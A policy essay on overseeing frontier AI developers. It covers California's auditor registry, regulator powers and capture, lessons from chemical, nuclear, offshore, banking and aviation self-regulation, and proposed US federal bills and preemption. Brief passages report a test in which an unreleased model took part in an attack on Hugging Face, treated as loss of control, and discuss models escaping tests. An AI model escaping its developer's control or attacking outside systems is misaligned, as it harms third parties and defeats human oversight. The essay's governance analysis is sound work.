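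A developer that hires one of these organisations gains little in court, because having been audited is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it. This protects injured people better than the early version would have, but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit. Customers may ask for audits, and other laws may create demand, as Illinois's will when its yearly audits begin. Otherwise, California could approve verifiers that few developers hire.

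AB 1405 regulates auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. The law covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it would probably apply to a check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing their own work or having other financial ties to the company. It also requires them to state what they could not examine and to keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond.

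Neither law stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still worry about losing next year's contract. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. This would address the problem more directly than a ban on result-based fees, especially if developers could not choose who assessed them.

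The trade groups that opposed AB 1405 called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records their argument that audits were premature until the state had qualified auditors and comprehensive standards. By July 2026 legislators had removed audit requirements from SB 53 and three other AI bills. But few people will train as AI auditors or invest in better methods while hardly anyone has to buy an audit, and the new registry sets some rules for auditors without creating much demand for their work.

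### Should powers wait for expertise?

The same circular argument applies to public regulators. Officials who do not understand frontier models may demand useless tests, miss real dangers and lose in court, so waiting until they know more seems prudent. The British government took roughly this position in February 2024, when it said that AI would eventually need legislation, but only once people understood the risks better.

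The usual reply is that a regulator gains expertise once it has powers and duties. Specialists have more reason to join an agency whose decisions matter, finance ministries pay for duties that a law imposes, and officials learn how companies manage risk by reading their internal documents. The AI Office's experience partly supports this. It launched in 2024 with a fixed date for its enforcement powers, and it had more than 140 staff before that date. Yet two years' notice was not enough to fill the office, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission still faced criticism over the resources for enforcement in October 2026.

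Britain's AI institute recruited many specialists without any power to compel companies, which is evidence against the claim that only legal authority attracts experts. A clear purpose, competitive pay and access to models may matter more to them. But the institute can see only what companies agree to show it. Developers with something to hide are the most likely to refuse, and what officials learn from other companies may not apply to them.

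Governments should grant regulators early powers to demand test results, incident reports and interviews with staff, with the money to use them, because these powers produce the information that regulators lack. An inexperienced regulator can use them safely. If it asks for the wrong document, the company loses some time and the official learns what to ask for next. There is a much stronger argument for delaying detailed rules on how to test a model, since a bad rule could push every developer towards the same poor method.

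It is harder to decide whether a regulator with few experts should have the power to stop a release. A mistaken order could cost a company a great deal, but without the power, officials might be unable to stop a developer from releasing a model they knew to be dangerous. A legislature could limit the power to emergencies, require advice from outside experts, and make each order expire after a few weeks unless a court extended it. This limited power would suit a new regulator better than an unlimited power or none.

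New powers also need the urgent investment in capacity that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but a legislature may grant the powers without the funding. A regulator with wide powers and no specialists may collect reports that nobody reads, while the public assumes it is checking them.

### Hiring from the companies

A regulator that learns mostly from the companies it oversees may start to see problems the way those companies do. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves an industry's interests rather than the public's, can occur without bribery. A testing institute that relies on companies to share their models voluntarily has a reason to soften its criticism, because an offended company could withhold its next model. A legal right of access removes much of that pressure.

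Recruiting from AI developers creates another risk, because former employees may share their old colleagues' assumptions or hope to return to a better-paid job. But they also know which records to ask for and which excuses are weak. The AI Office's early safety staff included Simon Möller from Google, alongside Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute and Jan Brauner from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND. Refusing to hire from industry would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, so it is more practical to bar recruits from cases about their former employers and restrict which jobs they can take next.

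California applies part of this approach to auditors. Under AB 1405, people who worked on a system at a developer cannot audit that work until 12 months after they leave, and nobody may seek a job with a company while auditing it. The 2025 version also barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after completing its audit. The final law does not, so an auditor could apply for a job with a developer as soon as the audit ends.

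## What happened in other hazardous industries?

Chemical makers, nuclear operators, oil companies, banks and aircraft manufacturers have helped oversee their own safety, usually because they knew more about their work than officials did. Some of these arrangements have run for decades, long enough for researchers and public inquiries to examine the results.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

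In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association did not expel anyone for falling short in the programme's first decade.

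King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic release reports that US plants must file with the federal government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and tracked whether the plant emitted more or less than predicted.

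Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but most of the acceleration came from non-members, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection, because membership made careless companies look careful.

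The finding that members did worse is uncertain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, though that test was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. They are more confident that the programme did not speed up members' progress.

Companies also chose whether to join, and those that found pollution hardest to cut may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. In an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they found an increase of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant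 size, and only in some of their calculations. The size of any harm therefore depends on the method, but they did not find in either version that the code reduced pollution on average.

Over the same years, however, members' plants seem to have had fewer accidents, by between 0.66 and 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and kills its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours. If so, a voluntary code for AI would be most effective against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and least effective against harms to outsiders.

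The chemical industry later accepted that lenient self-regulation was not enough. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every participant had to obtain independent certification from 2005. The studies of pollution cover only the years before that change, so they are evidence only against voluntary codes without outside checks.

Most company safety frameworks for AI resemble the early version of Responsible Care, because each company sets its own targets and judges its own progress. An equivalent study of AI companies would be very hard. King and Lenox could measure results only because a statute required chemical plants to report their emissions. Nobody has a similar measure of the catastrophic risk a developer creates.

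### Why nuclear operators did better

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every operator joined. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants to inspect and grade each site. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with their rivals', and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

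In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. Well-run companies therefore had a strong reason to put pressure on badly run ones.

INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered the plant to close. INPO rarely had to share its assessments with the NRC because operators knew that it could.

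INPO's contribution to the improvement is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a scheme at once, researchers have no companies outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, which may account for some of the improvement. Peer review and government inspection together missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

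INPO's secrecy is another drawback. Operators speak openly to its inspectors partly because INPO does not publish the inspectors' reports, but this also means the public has to trust that the system works.

AI developers could copy INPO's inspections more easily than the conditions that supported them. In INPO's early years, most US nuclear operators were regional monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so they lost no customers by teaching another company how to run a reactor safely. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable secrets. King and Lenox also note that antitrust law often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a shared code. A government that wanted an INPO for AI might therefore need to give it legal protection as well as a regulator to report to.

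### Did compulsory plans reduce pollution?

In the 1990s, fourteen US states required manufacturers to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Under the Massachusetts law, for example, a factory had to study where it used such chemicals and identify ways to use less, but it did not have to carry out the plan. This was a weaker form of management-based regulation than SB 53, which requires developers to follow what they write.

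Other states had no such laws, so Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not. She tracked changes at just over 31,000 plants. Those with a planning duty cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production in ways that created less waste.

Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that she had earlier estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants. The benefit appears to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. That fits one explanation of why planning works, which is that a company may not know of a change that would both save money and reduce pollution, because looking for it takes time. When a law requires the company to look, it will find the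 cheap improvements first, and once it has made them, another plan adds little.

Coglianese and Nash describe a Harvard conference where experts doubted that planning alone would lead companies to make large investments or change their business strategy. Coglianese and Nash conclude that planning programmes deserve wider use but are too unreliable to be society's main protection. A mandatory safety framework might similarly lead an AI developer to keep better records and test more, but it is less likely to make the company delay a profitable model.

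Plans also cost money. One conference participant guessed that the paperwork for a federal rule on preventing chemical accidents took companies close to 100,000 hours of management time a year.

The plants reported their own pollution figures, so part of the apparent improvement could reflect changes in how they reported. Bennear checked whether plants under planning laws reported on fewer chemicals. A second study of these laws, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that companies report, depending on whether regulators can verify the numbers. The same could happen with AI incidents. If California received more reports next year, developers might have become more careless, or they might only be reporting incidents more honestly.

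The states that passed these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that no study can fully control for. This is still the best-designed evidence on any of the instruments, because it compares thousands of similar plants under different laws. But it concerns pollution that plants release every day, so it cannot show whether planning prevents a rare disaster.

### Offshore safety after Piper Alpha

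On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines while Piper Alpha burned.

At the time, the Department of Energy both promoted oil production and enforced safety offshore, largely by checking platforms against detailed regulations. One of its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster and had not noticed how badly the platform's system for handing over maintenance work was working. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, reported in 1990 and made 106 recommendations. It concluded that the inspections had been superficial and that rules about equipment had drawn attention away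 from how companies managed danger.

The government accepted all the recommendations. It moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no role in promoting oil. Under 1992 regulations, each operator had to write a safety case covering major accidents, and a platform could not operate unless the HSE had accepted its safety case.

The reform kept specific rules. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explains that safety cases supplement targeted regulations for common and well-understood dangers. The operator has to manage the dangers those regulations don't cover, especially faults that become catastrophic only in combination.

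No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British platform since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters were already rare, and equipment, training and company attitudes changed at the same time. Injury figures cannot settle the question either. The National Academies warn that reducing everyday injuries may have little effect on the risk of an explosion.

For AI, the most useful part of the reform may be the HSE's power to reject a company's safety argument, which California lacks under SB 53. An AI regulator would have to judge a much less certain argument, though. Offshore engineers can calculate how fast a fire will spread and how long a wall will withstand it, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a model will try to escape from a test.

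### What is an approved code of practice?

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a much older example of co-regulation than the EU's AI Act. It requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive can, with a minister's consent, approve a code of practice that describes how to meet a duty in a particular setting.

Ignoring an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors accuse an employer of breaching a duty and show that it did not follow the relevant part of the code, section 17 of the Act requires the court to treat the breach as proved unless the employer shows that it met the duty in some other way. Suppose a code specifies a guard for a certain type of saw. A factory that instead uses a sensor to stop the blade would have to convince the court that the sensor was good enough.

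A British approved code has more legal weight than the EU's code for general-purpose AI, because the AI Act doesn't tell a court to presume that a company that rejects the EU code broke the law. A British-style code on outside evaluation would let a developer use another method, but the developer would bear the risk if that method turned out to be poor.

The broad duties in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act had applied offshore for eleven years when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, so well-drafted duties did not make up for weak inspection. An approved code can also become outdated, and its effect in court then favours companies that follow old advice. A legislature could reduce this danger for AI by giving every approved code an expiry date.

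### British banks before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks from the late 1990s until 2013, relied heavily on eleven short principles. One required firms to have adequate risk management systems, and another required them to keep adequate financial resources. The FSA described its approach as principles-based and let the banks' managers decide much of how to comply.

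Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, got most of its funding from financial markets rather than savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the money. Savers queued to withdraw their deposits that September, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The following month, the FSA published a report on its own conduct. It found that the FSA had planned to leave three years between full assessments of Northern Rock, the longest gap its system allowed, and had not given the bank a programme for reducing its risks. In 2009 the Turner Review, by the FSA's new chairman, added that supervisors had focused on whether banks had suitable procedures and paid too little attention to whether the banks' business made sense. An AI regulator would repeat this mistake if it checked that a framework covered every required topic but never considered whether its thresholds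 were sensible.

Principles were only part of the problem. Banks also had to follow detailed international rules on capital, the money that shareholders would lose before depositors do, and those rules set the minimum too low. The United States relied more on detailed rules and had a banking crisis too. British politicians had also urged the FSA to regulate lightly. The crisis is therefore better evidence against infrequent and timid supervision than against principles as such.

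### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. From 2009, Boeing managed these employees itself under a broad authorisation from the agency. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing, after an early safety assessment, and key FAA officials did not learn the full significance of the change. Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

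A US House committee investigation found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, nearly four in ten of the responding employees who did the FAA's work reported possible undue pressure. These employees judged Boeing's product for the government while depending on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

US aviation had long had a very good safety record under delegation, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the employees who did the delegated work and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with that work.

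The parallel with AI is close in two respects. Evaluators who work inside a developer, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, could face the same pressure if the developer chooses and pays them. Developers also keep changing models after testing them, by training them further or connecting them to new tools, so a regulator that relies on an early assessment could miss a change as important as the one Boeing made to MCAS. But aviation regulators could ground a known number of aircraft until Boeing fixed the fault, whereas nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

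### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Four conditions recur in these histories: a credible threat of legal action, regular inspection by someone able to find faults, a small number of visible companies, and hazards that engineers understand.

| | Credible legal threat | Inspection | Few, visible companies | Known hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Weak within the programme | None required | No | Mostly |
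| INPO | Strong | Frequent, by peers and the NRC | Yes | Mostly |
| State planning laws | Only for failing to plan | Varied | No | Yes |
| British offshore safety after 1992 | Strong | Yes, plus review of each safety case | Fairly few | Mostly |
| British banks before 2008 | Strong on paper | Infrequent at Northern Rock | Yes, for large banks | Poorly understood |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Strong on paper | Largely by Boeing's own staff | Yes | Not for the new software |

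British banks and Boeing had serious failures even though they were large, well known and subject to powerful regulators. Both lacked thorough independent inspection and had taken on a risk that few outsiders understood. Six cases are too few to separate these two causes, but they suggest that legal powers achieve little if officials seldom inspect companies closely.

King similarly writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who compare AI with nuclear power and other dangerous industries are "quite optimistic" that AI regulators can build on proven methods. That optimism is justified only where the conditions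 that made those methods work also hold for AI.

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition about companies. There are few frontier developers, and journalists, customers and governments watch them closely. They may also share some of the nuclear operators' fear that a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all. But a nuclear operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor. AI developers face more competitive pressure, and Anthropic weakened its pause pledge because it expected careless rivals to keep going.

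The legal threat is real in the EU and California, but much weaker in Britain, Japan and US states without their own laws. No authority has yet penalised a frontier developer under a law written for frontier AI.

Regular inspection of AI companies barely exists. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, and the AI Office's safety unit is about as small as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Governments could change this condition faster than the other three by paying for inspectors and giving them access.

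An understanding of the hazards is the hardest thing to supply, because money cannot buy it quickly. The National Academies recommend breaking a safety problem into parts and regulating each according to how well experts understand it. US pipeline regulators, for example, prescribe a specific protection against rust, because it works on nearly every steel pipe. They set a formula for the maximum safe pressure and let the company choose its materials. They require each operator to write a plan for preventing damage from digging in its own surroundings. Protecting model weights from theft is already a little like preventing rust, so regulators could prescribe some of the precautions. Keeping agents inside a test is more like preventing an offshore explosion, where separate faults combine in ways that no list covers. To oversee such tests, a regulator needs the developer's own argument that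 the test is safe, and inspectors who can tell when the argument is wrong.

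## Who would set the standards under the proposed US federal laws?

Congress has not passed a law on how frontier developers manage severe risks. By December 2026 its members had introduced several bills, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. The proposals differ mainly in who would decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough: a private verifier, the National Security Agency (NSA), a cabinet member or a federal judge.

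The table compares four proposals. The first row is based on the bill text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The other rows are based on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Who is covered | What the statute fixes | What an agency adds | Who judges the precautions | Who can stop a model |
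|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations. Duties grow at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and again at $5 billion plus $10 billion | Topics of the safety framework, yearly audits, incident definitions and deadlines | Minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for verifiers, higher thresholds | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce; courts review later |
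| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Testing, safety plans, public reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Registration of evaluators | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| American AI Security Act | Powerful foundation models | Government review before release, lasting 30 to 60 days | Commerce writes the regulations | NSA | NSA, since release generally depends on following its recommendations |
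| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year | Ability to shut a system down; incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security writes the rules within 90 days | Homeland Security, after an incident | Homeland Security |

### Private verifiers with a federal licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, Congress would define the aim of risk management. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license "independent verification organizations". These organizations would judge the largest developers using methods that the verifiers proposed and the under secretary approved.

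A model's expected benefits are meant to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion a year and puts the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe that kills thousands of people at 1% a year. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, less than the benefits, so on simple arithmetic the model passes. In the safety-case example from Buhl and colleagues, the acceptable chance of an event with 1,000 deaths was one in ten million a year, which is 100,000 times lower than 1%.

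The bill doesn't require verifiers to do the calculation this way, and they could give deaths much more weight. But unless the under secretary's rules settle the question, private organisations rather than elected legislators would decide how much danger the public should accept in exchange for a useful product.

The licensing rules are fairly strict. An applicant must submit its benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary must find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. A verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a stronger reason to be careful than California's SB 813 does, which they need because the federal bill also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct.

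At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will address any weaknesses, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether those steps are enough.

However, no clause plainly requires the developer to fix the weaknesses. The penalties cover refusing access, failing to report and misleading officials. The under secretary's rules must set out when corrective action becomes mandatory, but it is unclear whether this covers developers or only verifiers. If only verifiers are covered, a developer could publish a redacted copy of a failing report and carry on, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

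The duty to write a safety framework has a similar gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that frameworks must meet the under secretary's minimum requirements. But the bill penalizes violations of section 4, which lists the topics of a framework and does not mention those requirements. Congress could easily close each gap by adding a sentence to the bill.

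The under secretary's office would also need money. It would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, while the workplace safety regulator OSHA has averaged nearly eight years for one. The bill lets the office charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, and provides no other funding. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, adds that the under secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. If someone trained a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

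The thresholds partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which recommended selecting companies, for instance by their research spending, rather than models. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, including how it guards model weights and what it does with unreleased models, and that a company's total spending is harder to disguise than the computation used for one model. The FRONTIER Act uses spending to decide which companies have the heaviest duties, but it applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models would not be covered.

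The bill's incident rules improve on those in California's SB 53. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, and gives developers 72 hours to report it. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside this definition.

### Who could stop a release?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm threshold is the same as in the state laws, but the danger must be present or impending.

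The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days, though the secretary could renew it repeatedly on fresh findings. Until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a developer could lose six weeks of sales before any judge considered whether the danger was real.

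Anthropic's draft would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before a model is halted. The threshold for harm is about the same, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts pointed out in November that none of the incidents leading developers had disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

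Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from an official who is mistaken or politically motivated. This protection matters more since *Slaughter*, because Congress can no longer count on being able to give such a power to a body independent of the president. Getting approval takes time, however, and a judge who knows little about AI would have to choose between two sets of experts. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so the delay can be short if officials bring good evidence. Anthropic has an interest in making its own models hard to stop, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

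Both proposals would also bar the rest of the federal government from using other means to halt a model on these grounds, and the FRONTIER Act applies this restriction even to the president. LawAI gives the best reason for putting such a procedure in law. After one federal intervention in 2026, it objected that officials had been caught by surprise and had relied on legally doubtful powers, without due process for the affected company. In August, five Democratic senators made a related complaint about the government's treatment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Companies may accept an emergency power with clear limits because officials would otherwise improvise.

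The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security a stronger power. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. It might therefore not have applied to the attack that prompted it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

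### Should the government test models itself?

Another group of bills would have officials, not private reviewers, examine models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

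Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is persuasive for weapons, where the most useful evidence about what a criminal could do with a model's answers may be classified. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because a spy agency has no obvious advantage over academic researchers in studying it.

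The bill would give the NSA 30 days to decide on a model, which the agency could extend by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency would end up approving models by default. A president who disliked the law could therefore weaken it by leaving posts at the agency empty.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a similar system in July. His Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would also require developers to give the NSA access, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that testing before deployment would be mandatory but incident reporting would be voluntary. California requires incident reports but no official tests.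 Under Warner's bill, the government would learn more than California does about a model before release, but possibly much less about what it did afterwards.

Some members of Congress want Congress itself to make more of the decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that the Washington Democrat has not yet introduced as a bill. Congress would have to approve every AI company worth $1 billion or more, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also ban the release of superintelligence, which it defines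 partly by a system's ability to speed up AI research.

These proposals give the largest decisions to people whom voters can remove. But a vote on each company would encourage lobbying and favouritism, and members of Congress have no special skill in interpreting test results. The FRONTIER Act names no tests, which leaves that choice to others, but it also leaves the level of acceptable risk vague.

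### A ceiling or a floor?

A federal law could also override the state laws that already apply to frontier developers, which is called preemption. It has two main forms: a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than the federal law does, and a floor, which lets them require more but not less. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and California then required a report within 24. Developers could ignore California's deadline under a federal ceiling but would have to meet it under a floor.

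A weak federal ceiling can therefore leave people less protected than they would be with no federal law, because it overrides stronger state laws that a federal floor would leave in force.

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption would have covered laws on how developers build models, but not laws on how people use them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The lawmakers expected companies to use the preemption in court against a much wider range of state measures.

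The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. But it has no three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent unless Congress repealed it.

As a ceiling on state rules, the FRONTIER Act would be stronger than the state laws in some places and weaker in others. No state law includes its emergency power or its verifiers, and its definition of an incident is wider than California's. It penalises false information in some filings to the government, but its ban on false public statements covers only the reports that developers publish with new models, while the state laws also cover blog posts and interviews. It would also exempt some companies that California requires to write a framework. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue has to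 write one in California whatever it spends on AI, but the federal law would not require one unless the developer had spent $1 billion on AI over three years.

A more serious problem is that the ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce the frameworks that companies already have.

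California could argue that SB 53 is not "new", because it has been in force since January 2026. The federal bill doesn't define "new". But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so a court might well reject that argument. Congress could avoid the dispute by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

States would keep some power even under this ceiling. They could apply general laws that do not target AI developers, such as the unfair competition and nuisance laws under which California is suing OpenAI. They could also protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. State attorneys general could enforce the federal act themselves, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would put a state's lawsuit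 on hold.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal act a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. The act would override weaker state laws but leave "more protective" ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and at the end of November there was still no bill text.

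Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are more protective. SB 53 is difficult to compare with the FRONTIER Act because it allows much more time to report most incidents but has a broader ban on misleading statements. If a court had to choose between whole laws, California might lose its better provisions along with its worse ones. A revised bill should therefore require that individual requirements be compared and specify who makes the comparison.

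### One national rulebook

The case for a ceiling is that a developer sells the same model in every state. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government in June that the risks cross state lines, and that a law written by both parties would be more likely to outlast changes of government (*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

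CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's analysis also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. That many laws may be a real burden for a small company that uses AI in hiring or lending. The count is a weak argument for preempting frontier safety laws, because the three that exist share a template and apply their heaviest duties only to large companies.

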